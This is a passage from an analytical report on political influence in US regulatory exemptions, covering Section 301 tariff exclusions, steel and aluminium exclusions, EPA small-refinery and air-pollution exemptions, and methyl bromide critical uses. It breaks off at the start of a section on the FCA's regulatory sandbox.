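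Companies that owned subsidiaries in China gained little from lobbying. Among very large goods producers, lobbying added about 50 points for firms without a Chinese subsidiary and essentially zero for firms with one. With service companies included, the figures were 30 and 11 points. About a third of the very large applicants had a Chinese subsidiary, compared with fewer than 2% of large ones, so some of the country's biggest companies did badly despite having plenty of money for lobbyists.

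Eldes and colleagues think that officials were trying to limit the damage to the US economy while keeping most of the tariffs in place. On this view, USTR wanted to grant few exclusions, since a high approval rate would have made the policy look weak, and it gave them to companies that mattered most to American jobs and growth. Firms with factories in China were less attractive because some of the benefit would have gone to Chinese workers. The researchers also consider whether large firms simply lobbied harder or filed more requests. But large firms spent about as much per lobbying report as small ones, and firms that filed more requests were less likely to have each one approved.

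Other studies found smaller advantages. In Chor, Grant and Li's work, lobbying, filing through a representative and receiving a supportive comment letter each went with an approval rate between 3.4% and 9.1% higher, which presumably means percentage points. The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | Requests | Political activity measured | Difference in approval (points) |
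|---|---|---|---|
| Fotak and colleagues | 7,015, from listed firms | Contributions and all lobbying in the 2016 cycle, relative to assets | +3.9 (Republicans), −3.4 (Democrats) and +2.2 (lobbying), per standard deviation |
| Eldes and colleagues | Up to 52,746 | Lobbying on these tariffs, 2018–2020 | +10 to +16 |
| Chor, Grant and Li, in Xie | 52,746 | Lobbying on trade | Between +3.4 and +9.1 |
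| Yan | 52,745 | Lobbying on these tariffs by the applicant's corporate group | +5.0 |

All four estimates for lobbying are positive, but the firms that lobbied were probably the ones with the most to lose, so the true effect may be smaller than all four suggest.

### Republican counties

Officials could also have favoured places instead of firms. Lopatin and colleagues found that the probability of approval was 10% higher in counties where the Republican vote share was ten percentage points higher. If that increase is proportional, it would raise the approval rate from the average of 12.9% to about 14.2%, a modest difference.

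A firm in a Republican county may have no political connections, so this is evidence of a different kind of politics from the one Fotak and colleagues describe. The administration may have been looking after its voters. It may also have been compensating places hurt by the retaliatory tariffs that China aimed at Republican areas. Eldes and colleagues found no comparable advantage at the state level. Lobbying helped firms in swing states no more than firms in states that Hillary Clinton won in 2016, and it seemed to help firms in clearly pro-Trump states slightly less. Comparing states is crude, however, because a company's headquarters may be far from the factory that needs the imported part.

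### Favours or signals?

Eldes and colleagues looked for a quid pro quo by testing whether lobbying worked better for firms that gave heavily to Republicans, and found that it did not. This need not contradict Fotak and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. Suppose that USTR approved 10% of requests from firms that neither lobbied nor donated, 20% from firms that only lobbied, 15% from firms that only donated, and 25% from firms that did both. Donors would have an advantage of five percentage points, but lobbying would add ten points for donors and non-donors alike, so a test of whether donors gained more from lobbying would find no difference. Favouritism towards donors would appear in the separate estimates for contributions, which Eldes and colleagues report only in an appendix table and do not discuss.

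Eldes and colleagues' other argument against a quid pro quo is that firms directed about 54% of their lobbying reports on the tariffs at Congress, and only about 13% at USTR or the offices of the president and vice president. They doubt that a company would strike a bargain with a member of Congress over a decision that the executive made. This argument is not fully convincing, because members of Congress did contact USTR on behalf of particular firms, and a senator has an obvious reason to do so for a donor.

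Costly signalling fits much of the evidence on lobbying. In Chor, Grant and Li's tests, lobbying on the tariffs helped, but lobbying on unrelated issues made no discernible difference. The theory does not easily explain why lobbying worked best for large firms, since their lobbying should have given officials less information, as Eldes and colleagues acknowledge. Their explanation works only if officials also preferred large employers. USTR's criteria did not mention size, although an official could have considered jobs when judging harm to US interests.

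The penalty for contributions to Democrats is still the best evidence of a quid pro quo, since signalling cannot explain it, but it comes from one study of one administration and from fairly few donors. Fotak and colleagues studied listed companies, which all count as "very large" in the size categories that Eldes and colleagues used, so these were the firms most likely to receive political favours. The donors among them filed 2,114 requests, about 4% of the total. Private companies also have PACs, and the study did not count money given through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections and can hide the source of their money. Still, party favouritism on the scale that Fotak and colleagues estimate could explain only a small part of USTR's decisions, and they found no such pattern in the steel and aluminium exclusions.

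The evidence that lobbying helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that contributions did, but lobbying's effect is also easier to explain without favoritism. Large firms that lobbied probably did have an advantage, and some of it probably reflects greater need. It is uncertain whether USTR also rewarded Republican donors and punished Democratic ones, although it seems more likely than not that party ties had some effect.

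### After the application process closed

Most of the original exclusions had expired by April 2021, but USTR kept extending those for COVID-19 medical products and later revived some of the others. By late 2025, 178 exclusions were in force, including a group for solar manufacturing equipment. Days before they would have lapsed, USTR (2025) extended all of them to 10 November 2026. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), the extension was part of a trade deal between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, under which China would continue its own exclusion process, so it had little to do with individual importers. Walczyk (2025), in *USTR Extends Remaining Exclusions on Sec 301 China IPR Goods*, told importers that the exclusions would stay valid through 9 November 2026. In early November 2026, the same customs broker's website still listed them as set to expire.

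The administration mostly wrote exemptions from its newer tariffs into the orders themselves. The April 2025 order imposing "reciprocal" tariffs on most trading partners listed exempt products, including medicines and semiconductors. Nine days later President Trump extended the exemption to smartphones and computers, and in November 2025 he exempted coffee, bananas and beef. These are class exemptions, which importers did not have to apply for, so the smartphone exemption helped Apple and its competitors alike.

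The advocacy group Public Citizen called the 2018 exclusion process opaque and capricious. It wants officials to grant exclusions only through a rigorous procedure in which the agency documents and publicly reports applications, reviews and appeals. The 2018 process fell well short of that, but it left a public record of 45,929 refusals. When a president exempts products by order, companies can still lobby for their products to be included, but there is no list of the companies that asked and failed, so researchers cannot calculate approval rates.

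## Why did steel and aluminium exclusions show a different pattern?

While USTR was deciding requests about Chinese goods, the Commerce Department ran a separate exclusion programme for the tariffs on steel and aluminium. Neither of the two research groups that have studied it found that politically active applicants did better. Applicants' connections probably counted for little because most requests met no opposition and American steelmakers could block many of the rest. Fotak and colleagues instead credit closer oversight, but auditors' reports give that explanation little support.

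### How the process worked

In March 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security. Companies that used the metals in the United States could ask the Commerce Department to exclude products that American producers did not make in sufficient quantity or satisfactory quality. Commerce could also decide requests on national security grounds, but it had not done so by November 2019, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020).

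Commerce posted each complete request online, and American producers could object by stating that they could supply the product, or a suitable substitute, within eight weeks. From September 2018 the applicant could file a rebuttal, and the objector could answer it. The department's International Trade Administration weighed the two sides' claims and made a recommendation, and its Bureau of Industry and Security made the final decision. If no producer objected, the International Trade Administration did not evaluate the request, and the bureau assumed that the product was unavailable from American producers.

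The volume of exclusion requests overwhelmed the Commerce Department. *Troubling Relief* (Langevin, 2021) draws on two years with the contractor that supplied the evaluators. The department had expected 4,500 requests in the first year but received more than 106,000 in about fifteen months, partly because a company had to file separately for each size of a product, even when the sizes differed by centimetres.

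The two tariff programmes differed in several ways:

| | Chinese goods | Steel and aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | USTR | Commerce Department |
| Who could use an exclusion | Any importer of the product | Only the applicant, up to a stated quantity |
| Main grounds | Severe harm, lack of other sources, China's industrial plans | Whether American producers could supply the product |
| Approval rate | 12.9% | 74% of requests decided by November 2019 |

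USTR also had more freedom than Commerce in applying its criteria. GAO's *USTR Should Fully Document Internal Procedures for Making Tariff Exclusion and Extension* reports that USTR officials told auditors no one factor was essential. Commerce, by contrast, had to decide a fairly narrow question about supply.

On the other hand, a steel exclusion was a better gift for a political friend, because it did not also help the friend's competitors.

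### What the two studies found

Fotak and colleagues used the steel and aluminium requests to check their results for Chinese goods, where approvals had varied with firms' contributions to each party. They matched 14,671 requests to listed companies, and just under 89% of those requests were approved. They used much the same model as before but measured merit by the number of objections and the availability of American substitutes. They found no link between approval and either lobbying or contributions to either party, while the stated criteria had strong effects.

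Another team examined 163,522 steel exclusion requests filed by 957 firms, most of them private, between June 2019 and January 2021. Commerce approved about 61%. Firms that spent more on lobbying were less likely to win approval, as were firms that asked for larger quantities. Fotak and colleagues appear to have used only requests filed before mid-June 2019, so the two datasets do not overlap. Neither team found an advantage for firms that lobbied, and this result is more convincing because it comes from separate data.

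It is less clear why these firms did worse in the second study. The researchers suggest that officials may have been wary of appearing to favour them, or may have thought that large companies could absorb the tariff. But lobbying may not have been the cause. The study counted all of a firm's lobbying, whether or not it concerned steel, and the heaviest lobbyists may have been companies that asked for ordinary grades of steel, which American mills could supply. The researchers controlled for whether an applicant claimed that the product was unavailable or scarce at home, but applicants made that claim in 89% of requests, so the control does little to separate strong cases from weak ones.

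Foreign policy may have mattered. Requests to import steel from countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations succeeded more often, as did requests for steel from countries that had supplied a larger share of American steel imports before the tariffs. Officials may have wanted to avoid offending allies. Allies may also sell more of the specialised steels that American mills don't make, in which case these requests deserved to succeed more often.

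### Did oversight keep politics out?

Fotak and colleagues had expected this result. They argue that the steel programme was more transparent than the one for Chinese goods, and that Commerce's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, oversaw it. But USTR also published the exclusion requests it received and took public comments, so transparency alone does not distinguish the two programmes.

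The Inspector General did not review requests before Commerce decided them. It opened an audit in October 2018 and published its first warning about improper influence a year later. Commerce had already decided 54,895 requests by the end of June 2019. Officials may have behaved better because they knew they were being audited, but the auditors' findings were not reassuring.

*Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), a report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, warned of possible improper influence on exclusion decisions. The office examined more than 100 meetings and telephone calls between officials and interested parties and found no official record of the subjects discussed in any of them. Officials reconsidered several approved requests because an objector asked them to, although the rules allowed no appeals. They also changed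 a criterion for screening requests within days of hearing from an objector, apparently without consulting applicants. Jackie Walorski, a Republican member of Congress, said the findings confirmed "a thumb on the scale favoring objectors" (MLex, *Metal tariff exclusion report 'extremely troubling,' House Republican says*, 2019). However, the Inspector General did not show that any of these contacts changed a decision and had no evidence that officials withdrew the approvals they reconsidered.

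The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published its full audit, *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, in January 2021. The auditors tested 115 contested requests, 100 of them chosen at random. In 47 cases, the International Trade Administration had recommended refusal even though the objector's information was missing or incomplete. In 67, it had not documented how it decided whether American supply was sufficient. Senior officials could also overturn a recommendation without recording why. In one case, two technical experts concluded that an objector's welded pipe could not replace the seamless pipe an applicant needed. The agency recommended refusal anyway, and its officials could not explain why to the auditors.

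GAO also found that Commerce did not check whether applicants needed the quantities they asked for, or whether objectors could produce what they promised. Commerce refused 222 requests even though every objector had said that production would take longer than eight weeks. Officials said they had discretion to do this, since the imported product might take just as long to arrive.

Both tariff programmes therefore had outside auditors and poor records of how officials reached their decisions. Having an Inspector General may have discouraged blatant favours to donors, but the two programmes differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show this. The failures the auditors found would also have given officials plenty of opportunity to grant favours.

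### How much was there to gain?

Connections may have mattered less in the steel and aluminium programme because it approved most requests, and a company that expects to win anyway has little reason to ask a senator for help. Researchers could still have detected favouritism, because an approval rate of 89% left about 1,600 refusals among the requests that Fotak and colleagues studied, more than the number of approvals in their sample for Chinese goods. If connections had cut the risk of refusal from 11% to 7%, the gain would have been about as large as the one they estimated for a typical difference in Republican contributions, and a sample of this size would have had a reasonable chance of revealing it.

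The overall approval rate also hides a great difference between contested and uncontested requests, as GAO's figures for decisions up to November 2019 show:

| Requests | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, no objection | 46,244 | 7,404 | 86% |
| Steel, with objection | 2,533 | 11,329 | 18% |
| Aluminium, no objection | 7,311 | 582 | 93% |
| Aluminium, with objection | 531 | 478 | 53% |

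Nearly all refusals of uncontested steel requests must have been for technical errors, such as a wrong customs code, because Commerce could find that a product was available at home only if a domestic producer had said so. An applicant with correct paperwork and no objector was almost certain to succeed. Officials had little to decide in these cases, much as with a class exemption, so political connections had little chance to affect the outcome.

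Officials' judgement mattered mainly in contested cases, which made up about a fifth of the steel decisions. The approval rate in these cases was close to USTR's rate for Chinese goods. Comparing connected and unconnected applicants within this group would best test whether Commerce treated applicants more fairly than USTR did. The published test pools contested and uncontested requests, so an advantage confined to the contested ones could be hard to detect.

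### The power to object

A few companies filed a large share of the objections. GAO found that five of the 95 firms objecting to steel requests filed 49% of the objections. For aluminium, five of 23 firms filed 87%. Recycling Today, citing a New York Times report from August 2018, said that two steelmakers, US Steel and Nucor, had succeeded with every objection. The approval rate for contested steel requests was later 18%, so objectors usually won, but not always.

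Some of these objections were hard to believe. *Commerce Should Improve the Objection Process for the Section 232 Tariff Exclusion* (McDaniel and Brunk, 2020) compares the tonnage that steelmakers objected to in the first year with their 2017 output. The paper comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. Steel companies objected to 149.7 million metric tons of imports, or 183% of their total output. Nucor objected to about 1.7 times its production, US Steel to 3.3 times and AK Steel to 5.4 times. Most of their output presumably already had buyers, so their spare capacity was much smaller.

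These ratios do not prove that any particular objection was false. According to Langevin, companies often applied for far more steel than they normally used, which inflated the tonnage in dispute. A mill might also have been able to fill any one of twenty orders but not all twenty. But Commerce judged each objection separately and did not verify capacity, so a mill could cite the same idle furnace to defeat one request after another.

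Filing an objection cost a steelmaker almost nothing, while the applicant kept paying the tariff until the Commerce Department decided. The department took an average of 270 days to decide the contested requests it had completed by June 2019, against a target of 106. A steelmaker that won an objection did not have to supply anything. One applicant told the department's Office of Inspector General that it had asked the successful objector for price quotes and received no answer, so it imported the product and paid the tariff. McDaniel and Brunk wanted objectors to prove that they could make the product, and to repay the duties with interest if they did not then offer it for sale.

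Critics described the pattern as cronyism. Reason's *Trump's 'National Security' Steel Tariffs Are Just Old Fashioned Protectionism* relied on Mercatus data showing that Commerce had granted only 1% of contested requests since June 2019, compared with 70% of uncontested ones. GAO's figure for contested requests was higher, at 18%, probably because GAO counted only decided requests and many contested ones were still pending. A low success rate alone is not evidence of cronyism, because the tariffs were meant to protect American producers and Commerce was supposed to refuse an exclusion if a mill really could supply the steel.

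However, both studies of the programme measured the political connections only of the companies that applied, not of those that objected. If officials believed a weak objection from US Steel because of its political connections, the model that Fotak and colleagues used would count the resulting refusal as an effect of objections, which they treated as one of the stated criteria. Favouritism towards steelmakers could therefore make the process look as if it followed its rules. This is a serious possibility because the Inspector General's examples of possible improper influence involved objectors, but nobody appears to have tested it.

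Producers also influenced the rules. Langevin reports that objectors lobbied successfully for a limit on excessive requests. New rules in December 2020 allowed Commerce to refuse a request when an American mill needed more than eight weeks to deliver but could still do so sooner than the foreign supplier. The same rules created class exemptions for 108 categories of steel and 15 of aluminium. Commerce estimated that these would remove about 5,000 requests a year, only 5.6% of the total. The steel industry still opposed them as "open-ended, blanket exclusions", according to Fastmarkets' *US steel industry objects to Section 232 exclusion process changes*. The industry argued that American mills could make many of the listed products. It also had a commercial reason to prefer the old process, because producers cannot object to individual imports covered by a class exemption.

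### The end of the programme

On 10 February 2025 President Trump revoked Commerce's authority to exclude steel products from tariffs and ordered it to rescind the exclusion process. The tariffs grew, and by July 2026 they were generally 50% on products made mainly of steel, aluminium or copper, and 25% on goods derived from them, according to *Commerce Department weighing more copper tariffs* (Hawkins, 2026). Commerce was then planning a process to extend the copper tariffs to more products. Some relief now depends on a product's origin and content. Commerce has defined how to measure the American content of certain metal products from Canada and Mexico, according to Law360's *US Sets Rules For Mexico, Canada Metal Tariff Discount*.

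Courts are still dealing with the old refusals. Mirror Metals, which imports specially finished stainless steel, filed 63 exclusion requests between October 2022 and March 2024. Outokumpu, a producer with a mill in Alabama, objected that the steel was a "standard product" it could make there. Mirror Metals replied with evidence including an email in which Outokumpu said it could produce one of the finishes only by using outside processors. Commerce refused all 63 requests. In August 2026 the US Court of International Trade ruled in *Mirror Metals, Inc. v. United States* (Kelly, 2026) that Commerce had relied on invalid objections and ignored some of the importer's evidence without explanation. The court gave Commerce 90 days to reconsider the refusals or explain them. If Commerce decides it should have granted the exclusions, it must put them into effect, even though the programme no longer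 exists.

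## Who received exemptions from environmental rules?

Exemptions from environmental rules have attracted as much suspicion as tariff exclusions, but far less research. In the two American programmes below, officials have often given nearly every applicant the same answer, and in one of them the answer changed with the administration. Excusing nearly everyone who asks is a *wholesale exemption*, which in effect sets the rule aside rather than selectively favouring connected applicants. Political influence may well explain such a decision, but the whole industry benefits, so comparing connected and unconnected applicants won't reveal it.

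### Small refineries and biofuel

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers to submit credits to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year to show that enough biofuel has gone into the country's petrol and diesel. A refiner can earn credits by blending biofuel into its own products or buy them from other companies. Many small refineries can't blend, and Congress exempted all small refineries until 2011. Since 2013, a small refinery has had to petition EPA each year for an exemption and show that the rule would cause it "disproportionate economic hardship".

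Congress did not define that phrase. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) interprets it as financial difficulty that is too large compared with what other refineries face, and acknowledges that the law sets no threshold for "too large". EPA must consult the Energy Department and consider its study of small refineries, along with "other economic factors". The department's first study, in 2009, found no disproportionate hardship, because in a competitive market every refinery would pay the same price for credits. Congress told the department to redo the study and ask small refineries for their views. The second study, in 2011, assumed that refineries that had to buy credits could face higher costs, and it found hardship at more than a dozen plants.

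The department still uses the 2011 scoring system. One part measures whether the rule burdens a refinery more than its competitors, and the other measures whether the cost threatens the refinery's viability. At first a refinery had to pass both parts. After Congress objected that this was too strict, the department began recommending a half exemption for refineries that passed only one.

GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022) lists these recommendations alongside EPA's decisions. The last column below shows EPA's original decisions, some of which it later reversed.

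| Year | Department recommended full exemption | Half | None | EPA granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 8 of 15 |
| 2014 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 of 13 |
| 2015 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 of 13 |
| 2016 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 19 of 19 |
| 2017 | 7 | 28 | 0 | 35 of 35 |
| 2018 | 10 | 21 | 5 | 31 of 36 |
| 2019 | 27 | 4 | 1 | 0 of 32 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | 0 of 28 |
| 2021 | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |

EPA granted 56% of the petitions for 2013 to 2015, most of which it decided under President Obama. It granted 94% of those for 2016 to 2018, which it decided under President Trump, and none of the 65 for 2019 to 2021, which it decided under President Biden. The change of president in 2017 was only part of the reason for the increase from 56% to 94%. Congressional committees had already pressed EPA to be more generous, and a court ruled in 2017 that its definition of hardship was too narrow.

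In 2022 EPA concluded that no refinery could suffer disproportionate hardship, because all refineries recover the cost of credits by charging more for fuel. It also withdrew the 31 exemptions it had granted for 2018, although it did not make those refineries comply retroactively in the usual way. GAO thought the evidence that all refineries recover the cost was thin, because the supporting studies covered only a few large fuel markets. GAO also found that in trades between companies of very different sizes, the smaller one's price for ethanol credits was 2.4% worse on average, though it could not say whether such a difference mattered to any particular refinery. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the 2022 denials, partly because EPA had not shown that the refineries seeking exemptions fully recovered their costs.

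The petitions for 2019 show how much depended on the administration. The Energy Department had recommended full exemptions for 27 of the 32, and EPA refused them all. EPA's *August 2025 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2025) reports that the agency later granted all 29 petitions it decided for 2019, 25 of them in full. Most of these were presumably the same petitions, and the refineries' circumstances in 2019 could not have changed in the meantime.

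### Decisions without procedures

GAO found that neither agency had written policies or procedures for these decisions, which it said "appear ad hoc". Representatives of 11 refineries could not tell why their petitions received the scores they did, and GAO's auditors could not consistently tell either. The Energy Department used its 2011 study as a manual, but the study did not explain how to score three of the eleven measures in use, and those three determined half of each recommendation. The study also lacked comparable information from larger refineries, so it could not show whether small ones suffered disproportionately. Schuck had similarly complained that the relief small refiners received in the 1970s was inconsistent.

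EPA officials told GAO that they had not written procedures at first because they expected the programme to last only a couple of years. When they considered a recommendation, they also took account of the current priorities the agency's leaders had given them, and senior managers made the final decision. EPA missed its 90-day deadline for 190 of 214 petitions. By early 2024 the two agencies had signed an agreement on how to consult each other, but GAO still listed as open its recommendation that EPA write procedures for its decisions.

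From 2016 to 2021 EPA treated nearly all applicants alike, so it can't have favoured many of them over the rest, although a process like this would make favouritism easy. There was more opportunity for it in the earlier years. For 2014 and 2015 the department recommended half exemptions for 14 refineries. If EPA otherwise followed the department's advice, it must have granted six of those petitions and refused eight. A researcher looking for favouritism could start by comparing the two groups.

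### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

EPA resumed using the department's scores in August 2025, three years after its officials had told GAO that they no longer found the scores useful. It also began granting half exemptions. EPA (2025) announced a smaller set of decisions that November, and EPA (2026) announced another on 3 August 2026. The agency decided 34 petitions for 2025 at the end of that month.

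| Round | Petitions | Full | Half | Denied | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 231 | 84 | 102 | 33 | 12 |

The refineries got at least some relief on about 80% of their petitions. Officials could now favour a refinery without refusing anyone, because a full exemption is worth twice as much as a half exemption. In the latest round, though, EPA says it followed the department's score unless other economic factors compelled a different result, and that its own review of each refinery's circumstances changed no decisions. This leaves EPA's managers less room for favours but makes the department's confidential scores far more important.

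That secrecy makes it hard to tell why full exemptions recently became more common. In August 2025 EPA gave them to 4 of the 30 refineries that had petitioned for 2024. A year later it gave them to 18 of the 34 that petitioned for 2025, using what it described as the same approach. Refineries may have had a worse year. The department may also have scored them differently, since it issued a new explanation of how it assesses viability six days before the decisions. The trade publication BIC Magazine reported that the exemptions were larger than expected and followed a week of intense lobbying by farm and oil interests. Because those lobbyists pushed in opposite directions, their lobbying explains little about why any particular refinery succeeded.

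### Large companies with small refineries

The law defines a small refinery as one that processes an average of no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, regardless of the size of the company that owns it. EPA notes that many belong to large multinationals. The latest list of full exemptions includes Chevron's refinery in Salt Lake City, and Marathon and Phillips 66 each received a half exemption for one plant.

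An official who exempts a multinational's small refinery is not necessarily bending the rules. Congressional committees had told the agencies that a small refinery could qualify even if it was profitable, because the test was whether the rule put it at a disadvantage. Congress may have chosen the wrong test, and critics find such exemptions absurd. After one was granted, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, a corn-growing state, objected that hundreds of millions of dollars in profit did not fit his idea of hardship.

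EPA does not always treat an owner's plants alike. Of HF Sinclair's five refineries on the latest list, EPA gave one a full exemption and two a half exemption each, refused one, and found one ineligible. All four of Delek's plants received full exemptions. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Delek's plants had stronger cases.

Two grants have attracted particular suspicion. *U.S. EPA grants biofuels hardship waiver to billionaire Icahn's oil refinery* (Renshaw and Prentice, 2018) reported one of them, citing unnamed industry sources who said EPA had exempted a refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, for 2017. The refinery's owner, CVR Energy, belonged to the investor Carl Icahn, who had advised President Trump on regulation until August 2017. EPA had refused CVR at least once before. The agency said its criteria had not changed, and Icahn denied using his access to the president to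 benefit his investments. By GAO's count, EPA originally granted every petition it decided for 2017, so the refinery would probably have received an exemption under any owner. If Icahn had influence, it more likely affected the general policy than this one decision.

The other case dates from the Obama administration. *EPA waives 2013 RFS for refinery after heavy lobbying* (Sapp, 2013) summarises a Wall Street Journal report about Alon Energy's refinery in Krotz Springs, Louisiana. Alon, which had not previously reported any lobbying, paid a Washington lobbying firm $60,000 in the quarter in which it applied for an exemption. By that August, the refinery was the only one of four applicants to have won one. EPA eventually granted eight petitions for 2013, as many as the Energy Department had recommended. The lobbying may have helped Alon get an early answer, but there is no sign that EPA ignored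 the department's advice that year.

No published study appears to have tested whether politically connected refineries were more likely to win exemptions. For most of the programme's history, such a test would have been nearly impossible. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* explained that EPA treated most of the relevant information as confidential and published only totals. EPA now releases some details of individual petitions, but only those filed since July 2022, according to its *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*. A study would also have to rely on only about 40 refineries, many of which share an owner.

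The closest evidence concerns enforcement of the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* uses close elections, where chance largely decides whether a company's favoured candidate wins, so it handles the selection problem better than the tariff studies could. Connected firms polluted as much as unconnected ones and EPA investigated them as often, but they faced less enforcement and lower penalties. The difference was greater for firms with ties to politicians who could influence regulators. Connections can therefore affect how EPA treats a company, although setting penalties is a different task from scoring a refinery's finances.

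### Exemptions from air-pollution limits

In March 2025 the Trump administration invited operators of power stations, chemical plants and other factories to request exemptions from recently tightened limits on toxic air pollution. They could apply by email until the end of the month. The administration relied on a clause of the Clean Air Act that lets a president exempt facilities if the technology needed to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. No president had used this power before, according to the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained at least 3,000 pages of the correspondence.

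One request came from Scrubgrass Reclamation, whose power plant in Pennsylvania burns coal waste and uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin. The company argued that keeping its compliance costs low was important to US security. President Trump approved the request eleven days later. By mid-July 2026 he had given about 200 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico two more years to comply, according to ProPublica. An earlier count of just over 180 facilities included 71 coal-fired power stations, more than any other category.

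ProPublica found few apparent refusals, although the administration had not announced decisions for makers of tyres, lime, or iron and steel. The approval rate seems to have been very high, both for coal plants and for the programme as a whole, but the exact figures are unclear.

A high approval rate limits how much officials can have favoured some applicants over others. If officials approve 95% of requests and half of all requests come from connected firms, the gap in approval rates is at most ten percentage points. It reaches ten points only if every refusal goes to an unconnected firm, which makes the rates 100% and 90%. If they approve 99%, the gap can't exceed two points. Officials also don't seem to have examined the applications closely. The president's proclamations misspelled the names of exempted plants, put a Louisiana plant in Alabama, and exempted another plant that may not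 exist.

The administration's later actions also suggest that it wanted to lift the rules for everyone. In February 2026 it repealed the tightened standards for coal plants, which in effect made their temporary exemptions permanent. Two trade associations had asked for a single exemption covering roughly 640 chemical and fuel companies, but the administration required each company to apply for itself. The resulting list of named facilities worked much like a class exemption for companies that applied in time.

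Connections may still have influenced which industries got the offer and how the process worked. Internal messages obtained by the Environmental Defense Fund show that a political appointee played a key role in setting up the inbox. The appointee had worked for an electricity company and a petrochemicals trade group. EPA's air-quality experts had no meaningful part in the decisions, and the agency said it had only forwarded the emails to the White House. This is good evidence that someone with industry ties helped design the process, but not that the appointee's former employers did better than other applicants.

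Larger companies may also have been more likely to learn about the offer. One businessman emailed the inbox to ask how a gas company should start. But sending an email takes little effort, so a small company that knew about the deadline could apply as easily as a large one.

### The government's reasons and the lawsuits

The White House said that critical industries could not keep operating under the Biden administration's rules because the rules required technology that did not exist. Several electricity companies had already said publicly that they were installing equipment to comply, so it is hard to believe that this was true of every plant. Some applicants also objected to the cost. Freeport-McMoRan, which runs a copper smelter in Arizona, wrote that its rule would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and barely reduce emissions, although EPA had earlier estimated that the rule would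 cut toxic metal emissions from the country's smelters by nearly half. Freeport may have had a point about the cost, but a high cost does not show that the technology was unavailable.

Barrett, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Even More Permission to Pollute*, a report for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a research group that monitors federal environmental policy, used EPA data to compare facilities eligible for the exemptions with those that were not. The eligible facilities released more harmful pollutants, broke air-pollution laws more often, and were more likely to affect poor and non-white communities disproportionately. These findings are a reason to worry about the exemptions' effects on health, but they are not evidence of favouritism. The facilities were eligible because they came under rules for toxic pollutants, so they would be expected to be more dangerous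 than average.

Community groups and environmental organisations have filed five lawsuits over the exemptions, which one coalition of 12 organisations called an "illegal scheme". When ProPublica reported on the cases in 2026, a court had combined four of them and they were still in progress. The administration had asked for their dismissal, arguing that the groups had no standing to sue and that the law gave the president the authority to grant the exemptions. Much of the public evidence comes from organisations on the challengers' side. The Environmental Defense Fund compiled figures on people living near the plants, and the Sierra Club obtained the records behind *These companies sidestepped EPA regs with a keystroke* (Northey and Reilly, 2025). These organisations may be selective about what they publicise, but the requests and the proclamations are official documents.

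### Methyl bromide

Exemptions from the international ban on methyl bromide shrank steadily. Farmers used this gas to kill pests in soil. Because it damages the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for "critical" uses. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that a use was critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative.

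Growers applied to their own government, which assessed their claims, decided which uses to nominate and how many tonnes to request, and argued for the growers abroad. A committee of technical experts reviewed the nominations and could recommend smaller amounts. The member countries made the final decision together.

The United States received by far the largest exemption from the Montreal Protocol's ban on methyl bromide. For 2005, the protocol's members approved about 16,000 tonnes for all developed countries. Roughly 9,600 tonnes, or about 60%, went to the United States, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, although the country had accounted for somewhat less than half of developed countries' consumption in 1991. American growers may have found the gas harder to replace, or American negotiators may have pushed harder. The members could not agree on the amounts at their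 regular meeting in 2003 and held a special one the following March.

The American exemption fell to about 3,200 tonnes in 2010 and 235 tonnes in 2016, and then ended. The European Union stopped using critical-use exemptions after 2008. Better alternatives contributed to the decline. Governments also had to justify each nomination again and show that they were looking for substitutes. Small refineries also have to reapply every year, so annual renewal alone does not explain the decline. The treaty's members expected the critical uses to disappear, whereas Congress set no end date for the refinery exemptions.

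International review was a limited check on governments. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued EPA for allowing new production while companies still held stockpiles of the gas. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that decisions by the treaty's members were not law that American courts could enforce.

In the United States, the EPA approved categories of use, such as strawberry growing in California under particular conditions, and any grower who fitted the description could buy the gas. Officials could have favoured particular crops or regions, but they had little opportunity to favour individual farms. The treaty also has a class exemption for fumigating goods to stop pests from spreading through trade. This exemption has no cap, and countries were still using thousands of tonnes a year under it after the critical uses had almost disappeared.

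## Who gets into regulatory sandboxes?

Officials could approve nearly every refinery petition or air-pollution exemption because each approval took little effort. A regulatory sandbox needs staff to supervise every firm it admits, so the regulator has to choose. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which runs the British scheme that many other countries copied, accepted 172 of the 629 applications it received from 2016 to the end of 2023, or 27%. The start-ups it admitted had more staff than similar start-ups outside and raised money more often. Researchers have studied these firms' finances far more than their political ties, so the evidence mostly concerns the advantages of size and money.

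### How the FCA chooses firms

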